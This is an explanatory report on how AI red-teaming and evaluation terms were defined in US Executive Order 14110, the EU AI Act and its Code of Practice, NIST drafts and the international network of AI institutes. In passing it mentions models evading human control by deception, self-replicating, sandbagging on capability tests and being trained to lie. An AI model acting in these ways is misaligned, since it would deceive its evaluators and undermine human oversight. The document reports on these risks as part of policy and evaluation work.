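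As of mid-2026, some academic and open-source researchers used the two tools, but there was no clear sign that the large laboratories or frontier-evals groups had adopted them. Groups that don't use the tools can still report carefully. METR, for example, publishes confidence intervals and explains how it treats cheating in its own reports. The usual objections to releasing full logs also apply to the shared format, though it accepts a score without them.

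Incentives may matter more than technical obstacles. Grinnell's museum could reward the collectors who kept its standard notebooks. The coalition offers major contributors co-authorship of its papers, which appeals to a doctoral student but not to a company preparing a product launch. METR has joined RAND, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard and others in founding the AI Evaluator Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the forum's first standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent testing of models by outsiders. The European AI Office has endorsed its main provisions.

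## Two legal texts that adopted the terms: the 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act

Security consultants and chatbot researchers can use "red-teaming" differently without much harm, but a company that must send its red-teaming results to a government needs to know which tests count. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave "AI red-teaming" an official US definition. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to perform "model evaluation".

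### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The Federal Register published the full order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines AI red-teaming in two sentences that combine ideas from several groups of testers.

| Wording | What it covers | Comparison with other uses |
|---|---|---|
| "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" | Any organised search for faults in software or hardware that uses AI | Security red teams also attack buildings and staff, while language-model researchers often test a model alone |
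| "often in a controlled environment" | Tests on a separate platform, as at DEF CON | Security red teams commonly attack the networks a client actually uses |
| "in collaboration with developers of AI" | Tests by employees and invited outsiders | Most of the jailbreakers on Twitter had no such arrangement |
| "dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods" | Specialists who act as attackers | Close to the security meaning |
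| "harmful or discriminatory outputs" | Dangerous, hateful or biased replies | Typical of language-model research |
| "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors, limitations" | Almost any fault, including bad arithmetic | Broader than either the security or the language-model meaning |
| "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system" | Help with crimes or weapons | The main concern of many frontier-evals groups |

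The definition's opening words set its only condition, that the test be structured and look for flaws. The order describes such testing as "often" done in a controlled environment with the developer's cooperation, and "most often" by red teams, so a test could qualify without any of these. A benchmark that counts a chatbot's sexist replies meets the condition, so a company could arguably report it as red-teaming even if nobody played an adversary.

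The definition is narrower than the older uses in another way. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wrote of flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, but the order's definition mentions only an AI system. It would exclude a military red team that asked whether the project was a good idea, and it might exclude someone hired to test a data centre's security by trying to steal a model. The order deals with theft elsewhere, by requiring companies to report how they protect their models.

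The definition sets no standard for the quality of the exercise. A company could satisfy it without naming the adversary it had in mind, deciding beforehand what would count as success, or giving the results to anyone who could delay a release. Feffer and colleagues later found these details, among others, missing from developers' public accounts.

Several of the order's definitions cite an existing statute, but its definition of red-teaming cites no source. The definition almost perfectly fits the DEF CON exercise, which the White House had backed less than three months earlier and which had a controlled platform, cooperative developers and challenges about discrimination. The exercise may have influenced the definition, but neither the wording nor the resemblance shows who advised on the text.

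### What companies had to report

The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed much the same rule a few months earlier.

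Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The pharmacy chain in the earlier examples would not have had to report anything about its chatbot, because the duty fell on the company that developed the underlying model.

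The timetable created a difficulty. Companies' reports were to begin within 90 days, but NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. For the six months in between, the order listed the subjects on which companies had to hand over any results they already had:

- making it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them
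- using software to influence real or virtual events
- a model's ability to replicate itself or spread

The order's definition of AI red-teaming covers discriminatory outputs, but the interim rule's list of subjects does not, so a company that had tested its model for racial bias had done red-teaming under the order but did not have to report the results. The listed subjects closely match the interests of frontier-evals groups. Others had paid little attention to self-replication in particular.

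The interim rule also covered only tests that a company had chosen to conduct, so a developer that had never tested for biological risks could truthfully report that it had no results. But companies had to describe what they had done to improve performance on the tests, so the government would have learned about fixes that developers often left out of their public reports.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which ended its instruction to collect red-team results. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. NIST continued to write about AI testing, and some voluntary government testing returned in June 2026. According to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, a new order provides for government tests within 30 days of a model's public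 release. An earlier draft had set 90 days, and industry leaders had reportedly wanted 14.

### Two meanings of "evaluation" in the AI Act

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU. Burden and colleagues noticed that the Act uses the idea of evaluation in two ways. Article 51(1) concerns models with "high impact capabilities evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Here, evaluating means measuring what a model can do in order to decide whether the extra rules apply. Article 55(1) requires the developers of those models to "perform model evaluation" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

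A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ computing operations would have been below the American reporting threshold, but the EU would presume that it poses a systemic risk, as it does for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

| | Evaluation under Article 51 | Evaluation under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is Heron as capable as the most advanced models? | How could Heron contribute to serious harm? |
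| Suitable test | Give Heron and its leading rivals the same benchmarks | Have 50 biology students plan laboratory work with Heron and 50 with an internet search |
| Possible result | Heron answers 70% of hard science questions, and the best rival answers 90% | With Heron, 30 students produce a workable plan, compared with 15 using the search engine |
| Consequence | The company argues that the extra rules shouldn't apply | The company has to reduce the risk and check that its safeguards work |

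If the company applied the Article 51 meaning to Article 55, it would run more benchmarks and learn that Heron was 20 percentage points behind its best rival, but it would never discover that Heron doubled the students' success rate. With the Article 55 meaning applied to Article 51, the company might find no serious danger and conclude that the rules didn't apply, even though whether they apply depends on capability.

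The order of the two steps also matters. If officials accepted that Heron was less capable than the leading models, the company would have no duty under Article 55 to conduct the trial. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) repeats this definition, which leaves open which capabilities to compare. Heron could be mediocre at history, law and mathematics but among the best at laboratory work.

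The word's two meanings are more likely to cause trouble when people use it on its own, for example if Heron's developer announces that it has "evaluated the model under the AI Act". For anyone who reads the whole text, a lawyer could fairly say that one word often has two meanings in a statute and that both articles state their purpose clearly enough.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations avoids some of these arguments, because officials can apply it without choosing a benchmark or a harness. But it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do, and computing power keeps getting cheaper. Estimates in 2025 suggested hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. The people who drafted the EU's guidance had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and asked the European Commission to consider thresholds based on capabilities.

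### The Code of Practice

That guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how a developer can meet its obligations. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others. Signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the Code is an adequate way for developers to show compliance, but the Code itself states that following it isn't conclusive proof.

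Nine of the experts led work on the safety and security chapter. Their chairs were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Bengio and one of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, had also helped write the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects the most advanced developers to test and secure their models.

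The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, contains the testing rules and a glossary. It uses terms from at least four groups.

| Source of the vocabulary | Terms in the Code |
|---|---|
| Frontier-evals groups | Elicitation, sandbagging, propensities, human uplift studies |
| Measurement and experimental science | Internal validity, external validity, statistical power, agreement between annotators |
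| Benchmark builders | Question-and-answer sets, separate training and test data, canary strings (markers that reveal whether test data has leaked into training) |
| Computer security | Bug bounties, insider threats, red-teaming of networks and buildings |

The glossary fixes the purpose of model evaluation under Article 55 by defining it as a technique for assessing systemic risk. Developers can choose from a wide range of methods, with benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and uplift studies listed as examples, but they must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Burden and colleagues had advised the people working out these requirements to consider the full range of evaluation methods, and most of their six paradigms, though not construct-oriented research, are recognisable in the list.

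Appendix 3 sets the standard of proof for evaluations. An evaluation has **internal validity** if its results are as accurate as possible within the test. To show this for Heron, the developer could repeat the trial, use enough students and check that the graders don't know who used the model. **External validity** means the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The developer might have to explain, for example, how closely a biology student's written plan resembles the work of someone with real equipment and a criminal purpose.

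The third requirement, **reproducibility**, means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The Code lets a developer show this by giving the materials securely to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. This is a sensible compromise for biological tests, whose publication might help a criminal, but it doesn't help an academic who doubts the result and can't access the materials.

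Appendix 3 doesn't mention construct validity, the main concern of Wallach and colleagues. Suppose Heron does badly on a large, carefully repeated quiz about viruses, and the developer concludes that it lacks dangerous laboratory skills. The quiz might measure memory for facts, while the dangerous skill is diagnosing why an experiment failed. An inspector could still object that the quiz lacks external validity, but the developer has no explicit duty to define "laboratory skill" before measuring it.

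The Code also uses "elicitation" slightly differently from testers. Frontier-evals groups usually elicit capabilities, whereas the Code defines elicitation as work to enhance a model's capabilities, propensities or effects so that evaluators can measure their full range. This makes sense for capabilities, since someone who steals the model might improve it too. It is harder to apply to propensities. If testers train Heron until it lies, they show that it can be trained to lie but learn little about how often the released version lies.

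The experts used "risk modelling" for tracing how a model could lead to harm, and explained that they had avoided the common synonym "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. They took less care with "red-teaming", which the glossary doesn't define. In the rules on evaluation, it means probing a model, while in Appendix 4, on security, it means checking who can get into a company's networks and buildings. A developer could therefore write truthfully that it had conducted red-teaming under the Code without making clear which kind it meant.

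### Independent evaluators and exemptions

The Code requires an evaluation by outsiders as well as the developer's own tests. An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would be a test case for this definition, because OpenAI had to approve the text.

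Evaluation teams are supposed to receive suitable access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, as well as enough computing power and engineering help. The Code treats 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations. This is fairly generous compared with METR's usual process, although a trial with human participants could take much longer. Team members can qualify with a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience, so a self-taught jailbreaker might be able to take part.

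One of the two ways a developer can avoid the outside evaluation is to look for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and find none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other route is to show that the new model is at least as safe as an older one that has already passed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Comparing scores, which was part of Article 51, can therefore also help a developer avoid a duty under Article 55. If Heron 2 scored 79% on 200 questions and Heron scored 80%, chance alone could easily explain the difference. The Code calls for a wide safety margin for such errors but doesn't specify how wide.

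After a model's release, the Code provides something close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as private data and disclosure. In most cases, a developer can't delay publication for more than 30 working days.

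These evaluators have to apply, and each developer writes and publishes its own selection criteria, so the protection doesn't cover everyone who finds a flaw on their own. It is still a clearer promise than testers get from ordinary terms of service.

Frontier-evals groups have also helped developers put the Code into practice. METR (2025) published a template for the safety framework that each signatory must write, with sections on acceptable risk, evaluation standards and qualified teams. Anyone may copy it without permission. METR noted that the template didn't necessarily represent its idea of a good framework, but a company short of time may well use it as a starting point.

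### How much testing the EU can demand

EU law requires officials to act proportionately, so the Commission can't order every test that might be informative. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) translate this principle into terms that testers can use. The paper grew out of workshops held by the AI Office, where nine of the 22 authors worked. The others included researchers from RAND, Apart Research and several universities. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) states that the paper doesn't represent the Commission's official view.

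EU law sets three conditions for a proportionate measure. An evaluation is suitable if it provides a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues would judge this by how realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous the evaluation is. An evaluation is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information with a smaller burden. The burden includes money, staff time and intrusion, such as access to a company's most sensitive files. Finally, the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

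For example, suppose experts rate four tests of Heron's hacking ability from 0 to 10 for how much each reveals, and officials consider 3 the minimum.

| Test | Information | Cost | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz on security terms | 2 | €1,000 | Unsuitable, because it reveals too little |
| Search for planted flaws in a short piece of code | 4 | €20,000 | Suitable and necessary |
| Old collection of hacking puzzles | 4 | €60,000 | Unnecessary, because the search for planted flaws reveals as much for less |
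| Attack on complete programs | 8 | €300,000 | Suitable and necessary |

Officials would then have to choose between the €20,000 test and the €300,000 one, based on how dangerous Heron appears to be and how much its developer can afford. Mougan and colleagues would also consider whether the developer caused its own difficulties, as might be the case if it scheduled a launch for the following week and then said it had no time for testing.

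Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap test and moving to a harder one if the result is worrying or unclear. Their example uses three real tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval points the model towards the relevant code, so a failure is reassuring but a success proves little. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym covers the largest variety of flaws and appears to cost the most. They conclude that each could be the right choice in some cases, but they don't give prices or a common score for the three. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the colleagues, co-created HonestCyberEval.

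The approach is reasonable, but it assumes that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. A model might instead fail because it refuses to continue, as Dubois and colleagues found, or because it is sandbagging. A developer that stopped after the less intensive test would not learn that the more intensive one was needed. The Code reduces this danger by requiring a full assessment with strong elicitation before a model goes on the market. But between full assessments, developers may use lighter tests that don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3.

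Real tests are also harder to rank than the invented ones. One may better show whether a model can find flaws, while another better shows whether it can exploit them. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture this difference, and that officials will sometimes have to rely on judgement. They want test designers to publish each evaluation's burden along with what it reveals, which would at least give officials something to compare.

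### Enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the Commission's powers from that date as requesting information, demanding access to models and recalling them.

The Commission can also conduct evaluations itself under Article 92. These are closer to an official inspection than to a capability comparison or a developer's own search for risks. In spring 2026 the Commission consulted on detailed rules for these evaluations and for enforcement proceedings. Responses included the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). By early October 2026 the enforcement powers were two months old, and the courts had not had time to settle what counts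 as an adequate model evaluation.

The AI Office will need people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. In their statement on the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and cited the UK AI Security Institute as an example of how to recruit them. If the AI Office follows this advice, it will probably hire from the same small community whose terms it has to interpret. The paper by Mougan and colleagues already has one author, Max Hasin, affiliated with both the AI Office and METR.

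### Priorities and methods

There is good evidence that some of one group's priorities entered these texts along with its vocabulary. Under the Code, every signatory must analyse four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. All four correspond to abilities on the list that Shevlane and colleagues published in 2023. When identifying other risks, developers must draw on a longer list that includes discrimination, privacy and mental health, but they may conclude that none of these is systemic for their model. The interim list in the American order was similarly selective.

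The Code's drafters were not entirely free to choose which risks to prioritize, however, because the AI Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination is difficult to fit into that category, however serious it is, because a weak model can also discriminate against job applicants. Other EU laws still apply to discrimination. The Act therefore already prioritized frontier capabilities when Samwald and colleagues wrote their guidance.

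The borrowed methods are easier to defend, because officials who wanted to know in 2023 whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon had few other testers to turn to. The concepts of uplift and elicitation let them ask a developer, for example, what the students in a trial could do without the model, or whether the testers had tried a version that didn't refuse. Samwald and colleagues also added standards of validity that apply equally to frontier-evals groups and everyone else. The term "red-teaming" was less useful to officials because the order defined it so broadly and the Code didn't define it.

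Most of these methods would work just as well for other harms. A fairness auditor could use the Code's rules on validity, reproducibility and outside access to examine how Heron treats job applicants with foreign names. The Code would require Heron's developer to commission that work only if the developer had first decided that the risk was systemic.

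## Glossaries written by NIST and the international network of AI institutes

Neither the American order nor the EU's Code of Practice settled the meaning of "red-teaming". Standards bodies define terms more slowly, by publishing a definition, asking the people who would have to use it for objections, and revising the wording until enough of them accept it. NIST, the US standards agency, started this work for AI testing in 2025. A network of government AI institutes completed a guide with its own glossary in July 2026.

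### NIST's outline for a testing standard

Technical standards usually come from committees of experts who have to reach consensus, which can take a long time. Many people who know a lot about AI have never sat on one. In March 2025 NIST therefore began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", thorough proposals that a committee can use as its starting point. As NIST describes the process, a definition passes through four steps:

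1. NIST asks the public which topics need a standard and picks some of them.
2. It publishes an outline and collects comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it after further rounds of comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards committee, which can change it again.

The committee for AI testing is INCITS/AI, which represents the United States on a joint subcommittee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. If the subcommittee takes up the proposal, NIST expects to have no more say over the final text than any other contributor.

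NIST's outline *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (July 2025) defines the four terms in the acronym TEVV: testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Evaluation, the broadest, means using a documented method to decide whether, or how far, something meets a documented set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification compares a product with the specification its makers received, while validation compares it with the needs of the people who will use it. A developer could verify the pharmacy's chatbot by checking it against its specification, but validating it requires some knowledge of the pharmacy's customers.

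In this scheme, testing is only one way to evaluate. A tester measures a defined characteristic by a strict procedure that other people can repeat. A pharmacy chain that interviews customers about its chatbot is evaluating the chatbot but not testing it. The acronym obscures this relationship because it lists the four words side by side and puts testing first.

NIST took its definitions of verification and validation from the ISO 9000 family of quality management standards, and based its definition of testing on the ISO 17000 family, which covers inspection and certification. It wants AI testers to use these words as people in medicine, manufacturing and nuclear energy already do. An auditor of medical devices could then read a report on an AI system without learning a new vocabulary. But these words can also lead readers to expect more than AI testers can deliver. NIST accepts that nobody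 can formally verify most large models, and that some goals are too vague to turn into a specification.

In the outline, NIST also observes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses in AI and in other fields, and it intends to avoid such inconsistencies in the standard. The outline's table of definitions has no entry for the term, however. According to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme separates red-teaming, which looks for adversarial or malicious uses, from model testing and from field tests with human users. Under the 2023 order, all three could have counted as red-teaming.

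NIST considers some ambiguity harmless as long as readers can tell the meanings apart. For instance, AI researchers call the examples they hold back from training "test data", even when nobody is testing a product in the ISO sense.

Anyone could email comments on the outline until 12 September 2025, even as bullet points, and NIST invited organisations to hold listening sessions for people who preferred to talk. Several industry groups wrote on the last day. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, agreed that rigorous TEVV is essential for trust. The trade association TechNet (2025) also sent a letter, and *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025) praised the zero-draft process on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. These organisations employ people to follow government consultations, so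 they were probably more likely to hear about the outline than a jailbreaker on Discord, who had the same right to comment.

As of 30 July 2026, the project's page still had only the outline for TEVV. The pilot's other zero draft, on documenting models and datasets, had reached the third step that month.

### Hugging Face's objection

Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models and data, lists a letter on the TEVV outline among its September 2025 policy submissions. In it, the company objected that NIST saw evaluation "exclusively through the TEVV perspective" and named five other kinds that the standard should recognise: benchmarking, safety evaluations, construct-oriented measurement, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. These five and TEVV are the six paradigms in the survey by Burden and colleagues, which the letter links to.

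The objection depends partly on what TEVV means. Burden and colleagues used the term for one small research tradition, whose members seek formal guarantees, while NIST uses it for nearly everything an organisation might do to assess a system. The outline mentions benchmarking and interviews with users and recommends borrowing from psychology and anthropology. If TEVV has NIST's broad meaning, much of what Hugging Face wanted to add was already in the outline.

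Exploratory research is a better example of a gap. NIST's definition of evaluation requires a documented set of criteria, and the outline describes an organisation that knows what it needs from a product. A researcher who notices that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A" wants to find out why, and has no requirement to test the model against. Under NIST's definition, her experiments might not count as an evaluation until she has decided what the model ought to do.

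Hugging Face also wanted the standard to explain how to measure abilities that can't be observed directly, and linked to *Position*, the paper by Wallach and colleagues on social-science measurement. It suggested checking whether a model still does well when a multiple-choice question is changed to fill-in-the-blank, or when the options are reordered. If the pharmacy's chatbot identifies a dangerous combination of medicines only when the correct answer is option C, its correct answer is poor evidence that it can identify dangerous combinations in general.

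In their survey, Burden and colleagues sorted papers to describe how researchers work, and Hugging Face turned the resulting categories into a list of what a standard ought to cover. The survey alone doesn't justify that step, since the existence of a research tradition doesn't show that companies should follow it. But it gave Hugging Face names for practices that the outline had grouped together or left out. Whether this changes the standard won't be clear until NIST publishes a full draft.

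### The draft on automated benchmarks

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requests comments on AI 800-2, a draft that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released on 30 January 2026. The draft covers benchmarks that software can run and score without a person judging each answer. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies that build, buy or test AI systems, and adoption is voluntary. It includes a glossary, and CAISI asked which other common terms it should define or encourage the whole field to standardise.

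The draft covers an evaluation from beginning to end. Evaluators define their objective and choose a benchmark, then design a procedure, run it, record the results and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse the results, share the details and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. Four principles guide the design of the procedure: comparability between models, external validity, control of costs and "performance optimization", which frontier-evals groups call capability elicitation.

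Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises this structure but argues that the draft concentrates too much on accuracy and calls for reliability as a fifth principle. Suppose two chatbots each answer 70% of the pharmacy's 200 questions correctly, and the chain asks every question five times. One chatbot always fails on the same 60 questions. The other has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, so it will answer only about 34 of the 200 correctly all five times (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The chain could send the first chatbot's 60 questions to a pharmacist, but it can't do the same for the second because it can't predict which questions will go wrong.

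The Princeton researchers based their advice on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They divided reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, the model's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of the harm when it fails. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of the first three improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. One was τ-bench, whose faulty answer keys Kirgis and colleagues had also examined. A wrong key can make a model look overconfident when it gave high confidence to a correct answer.

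"Reliability" also has two meanings in NIST's own publications. The agency's general framework for AI risk uses an engineering definition, in which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. The TEVV outline includes a planned definition of the reliability of "a TEVV approach", which is a property of the test, so a reliable test can consistently show that a chatbot is unreliable. A buyer who reads that an evaluation was "reliable" needs to know which meaning the evaluator intended.

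A second criticism came from 18 civil-rights and consumer groups. For NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance used the draft to test whether several language models steered home buyers by race when recommending houses. The alliance concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later instruction and still never look for discrimination.

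NFHA therefore wanted evaluators in areas such as housing, lending and employment to check for two kinds of discrimination from civil-rights law. In disparate treatment, for example, a model might give different recommendations to two buyers whose requests differ only by race. Disparate impact can arise from a rule that looks neutral, such as recommending only houses near a buyer's present home, which might keep a segregated city segregated even if the model never considers race. NFHA asked NIST to define discriminatory outputs as a kind of worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess.

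The alliance's own trial supports another of its points, since automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompts that people found by reading the raw answers. The alliance also learned that an evaluation can stop working if a company withdraws the language model used as the judge. However, several of the alliance's recommendations would have NIST "require" things in a voluntary document. CAISI could reply that its steps apply to any quality an evaluator chooses, including fairness. The alliance would presumably answer that hurried evaluators choose the qualities suggested by the examples in the guidance.

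Both groups of critics accepted the draft's procedure but disagreed with its priorities. A better glossary wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because people can share a definition of "robustness" and still disagree about whether to spend the budget on robustness or on racial bias.

NIST appears not to have finished AI 800-2 by July 2026, when the international network still cited the January draft. In August, NIST published another draft on evaluation, AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for tailoring an assessment to an organisation. The organisation uses "Events" and "Tools" to examine its system and produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure.

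NIST listed the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification first among the subjects for comment. It was asking the public about four words that it had defined a year earlier, in a document that added several new ones. NIST may have repeated the question out of patience, since a definition that testers reject is of little use. It also has other glossaries, including one at the end of its report AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025) and another that AI Standards Hub lists as *The Language of Trustworthy AI*. An evaluator who wants the official American meaning of a term therefore has several places to look. Comments on AI 200-2 closed on 6 October 2026, so it too was still a draft.

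### Safety, security and measurement

Several of the bodies that write these documents have dropped "safety" from their names. Governments generally used the word when they began setting up institutes to test advanced AI in 2023. The institutes formed a network in November 2024, and within little more than a year the British institute, the US institute and the network had all removed it.

| Body | Original name | Name adopted in 2025 |
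|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June) |
| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December) |

"Safety" can cover almost any harm, from a dangerous medical answer to a system that nobody can switch off. The American institute used the word alongside "responsible" design and deployment in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). The word's breadth helped people with different worries work under one name, but it also made the word a political target. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American institute's new name, he complained about "censorship and regulations" and told the renamed centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

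FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as more or less the same after the renaming, since it would still test models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. His examples did not include discrimination or loss of control.

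"Security", the British choice, brings to mind an attacker. The word suits tests of whether a model helps people write malicious software or make weapons, but it is less natural for harm without an attacker, such as bad dieting advice.

The term "measurement" doesn't refer to any harm. A government that fears catastrophe can measure AI systems, and so can one that mainly wants its hospitals and companies to adopt them. The term resembles what Star and Griesemer called a boundary object, because members with different aims can all accept it. In February 2026, two members described the same agreement in terms of different aims. The British institute said that shared ways of understanding AI would "build trust and support confident adoption". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American centre takes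 part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

Not every member followed. Canada and Singapore still have AI Safety Institutes, while the French body has both "evaluation" and "security" in its name. People also confuse the old and new names. The 18 organisations that signed the housing alliance's letter thanked the "Center for AI Safety and Innovation", which doesn't exist. The network's bibliography lists two posts from 2025 under the British institute's old name and one from 2024 under its new name. NIST says CAISI founded the network in November 2024, although the name CAISI only came into use seven months later.

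A broader change came in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST's page on TEVV is now titled *SI measurement and evaluation*. It dates the agency's SI evaluation back to fingerprint-matching systems in the late 1960s, and still describes the US AI Safety Institute as new.

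Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the order does not change the wording of statutes and, for now, gives the new term the same legal scope as the old one. The order also directs officials to develop a possible new definition within 60 days. By then, an outline for four much less well-known words had been at NIST for more than a year.

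### What the network agreed on

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025 and published their conclusions in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement, some of which were probably uncontroversial. For example, it says that evaluators should have a clear objective, explain their methods, report how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

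A longer document followed in July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul. It gives outside evaluators practical advice on running existing automated tests, and builds on AI 800-2 and on research by several of the groups that test AI. The bibliography includes work by METR, RAND, and Wallach and colleagues, as well as the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. The network advises evaluators to write down exactly which ability they want to measure, what they are leaving out, and why the chosen tasks are evidence of that ability. The EU's Code does not explicitly require this.

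The two bodies' definitions still don't match.

| Term | NIST | International network |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Deciding whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria, by a documented method (TEVV outline) | A set of tasks presented to a model |
| Testing | One method of evaluation, which measures defined characteristics by a repeatable procedure (TEVV outline) | A "testing run" is a set of evaluations that covers several areas of ability |
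| Capability elicitation | "Performance optimization" (AI 800-2) | Experiments that unlock or enhance a trained model's ability, in order to measure it at the level relevant to the evaluation |

For NIST, an evaluation may contain tests, while for the network, a testing run contains evaluations. Suppose the pharmacy chain puts three sets of questions to a chatbot and then decides whether to launch it. NIST would count one evaluation that used three tests, while the network would count three evaluations in one testing run. When the network's members advise people to report each evaluation separately, a reader who uses NIST's terms will expect one report, and a reader who uses the network's terms will expect three.

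The network notes in a footnote that other people often call a single set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity, which lets readers translate between the two usages. However, the document uses "evaluation" inconsistently. It lists human uplift studies among the evaluations it will not cover, but these studies give tasks to people, with or without a model to help them, so they would not be evaluations by the glossary's definition.

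The network states explicitly that "capability elicitation" and "performance optimization" refer to the same work, which should help a NIST engineer and a METR researcher read each other's reports. But "elicitation" implies that the ability was already in the model, while "optimization" implies that the tester may have added something. For example, if a pharmacy chain gives its chatbot a database of drug interactions and the score rises from 70% to 90%, it is unclear whether the chain has revealed an ability or supplied one. The network's definition covers both "unlocking" and "enhancing", so evaluators can agree on the term without resolving that question.

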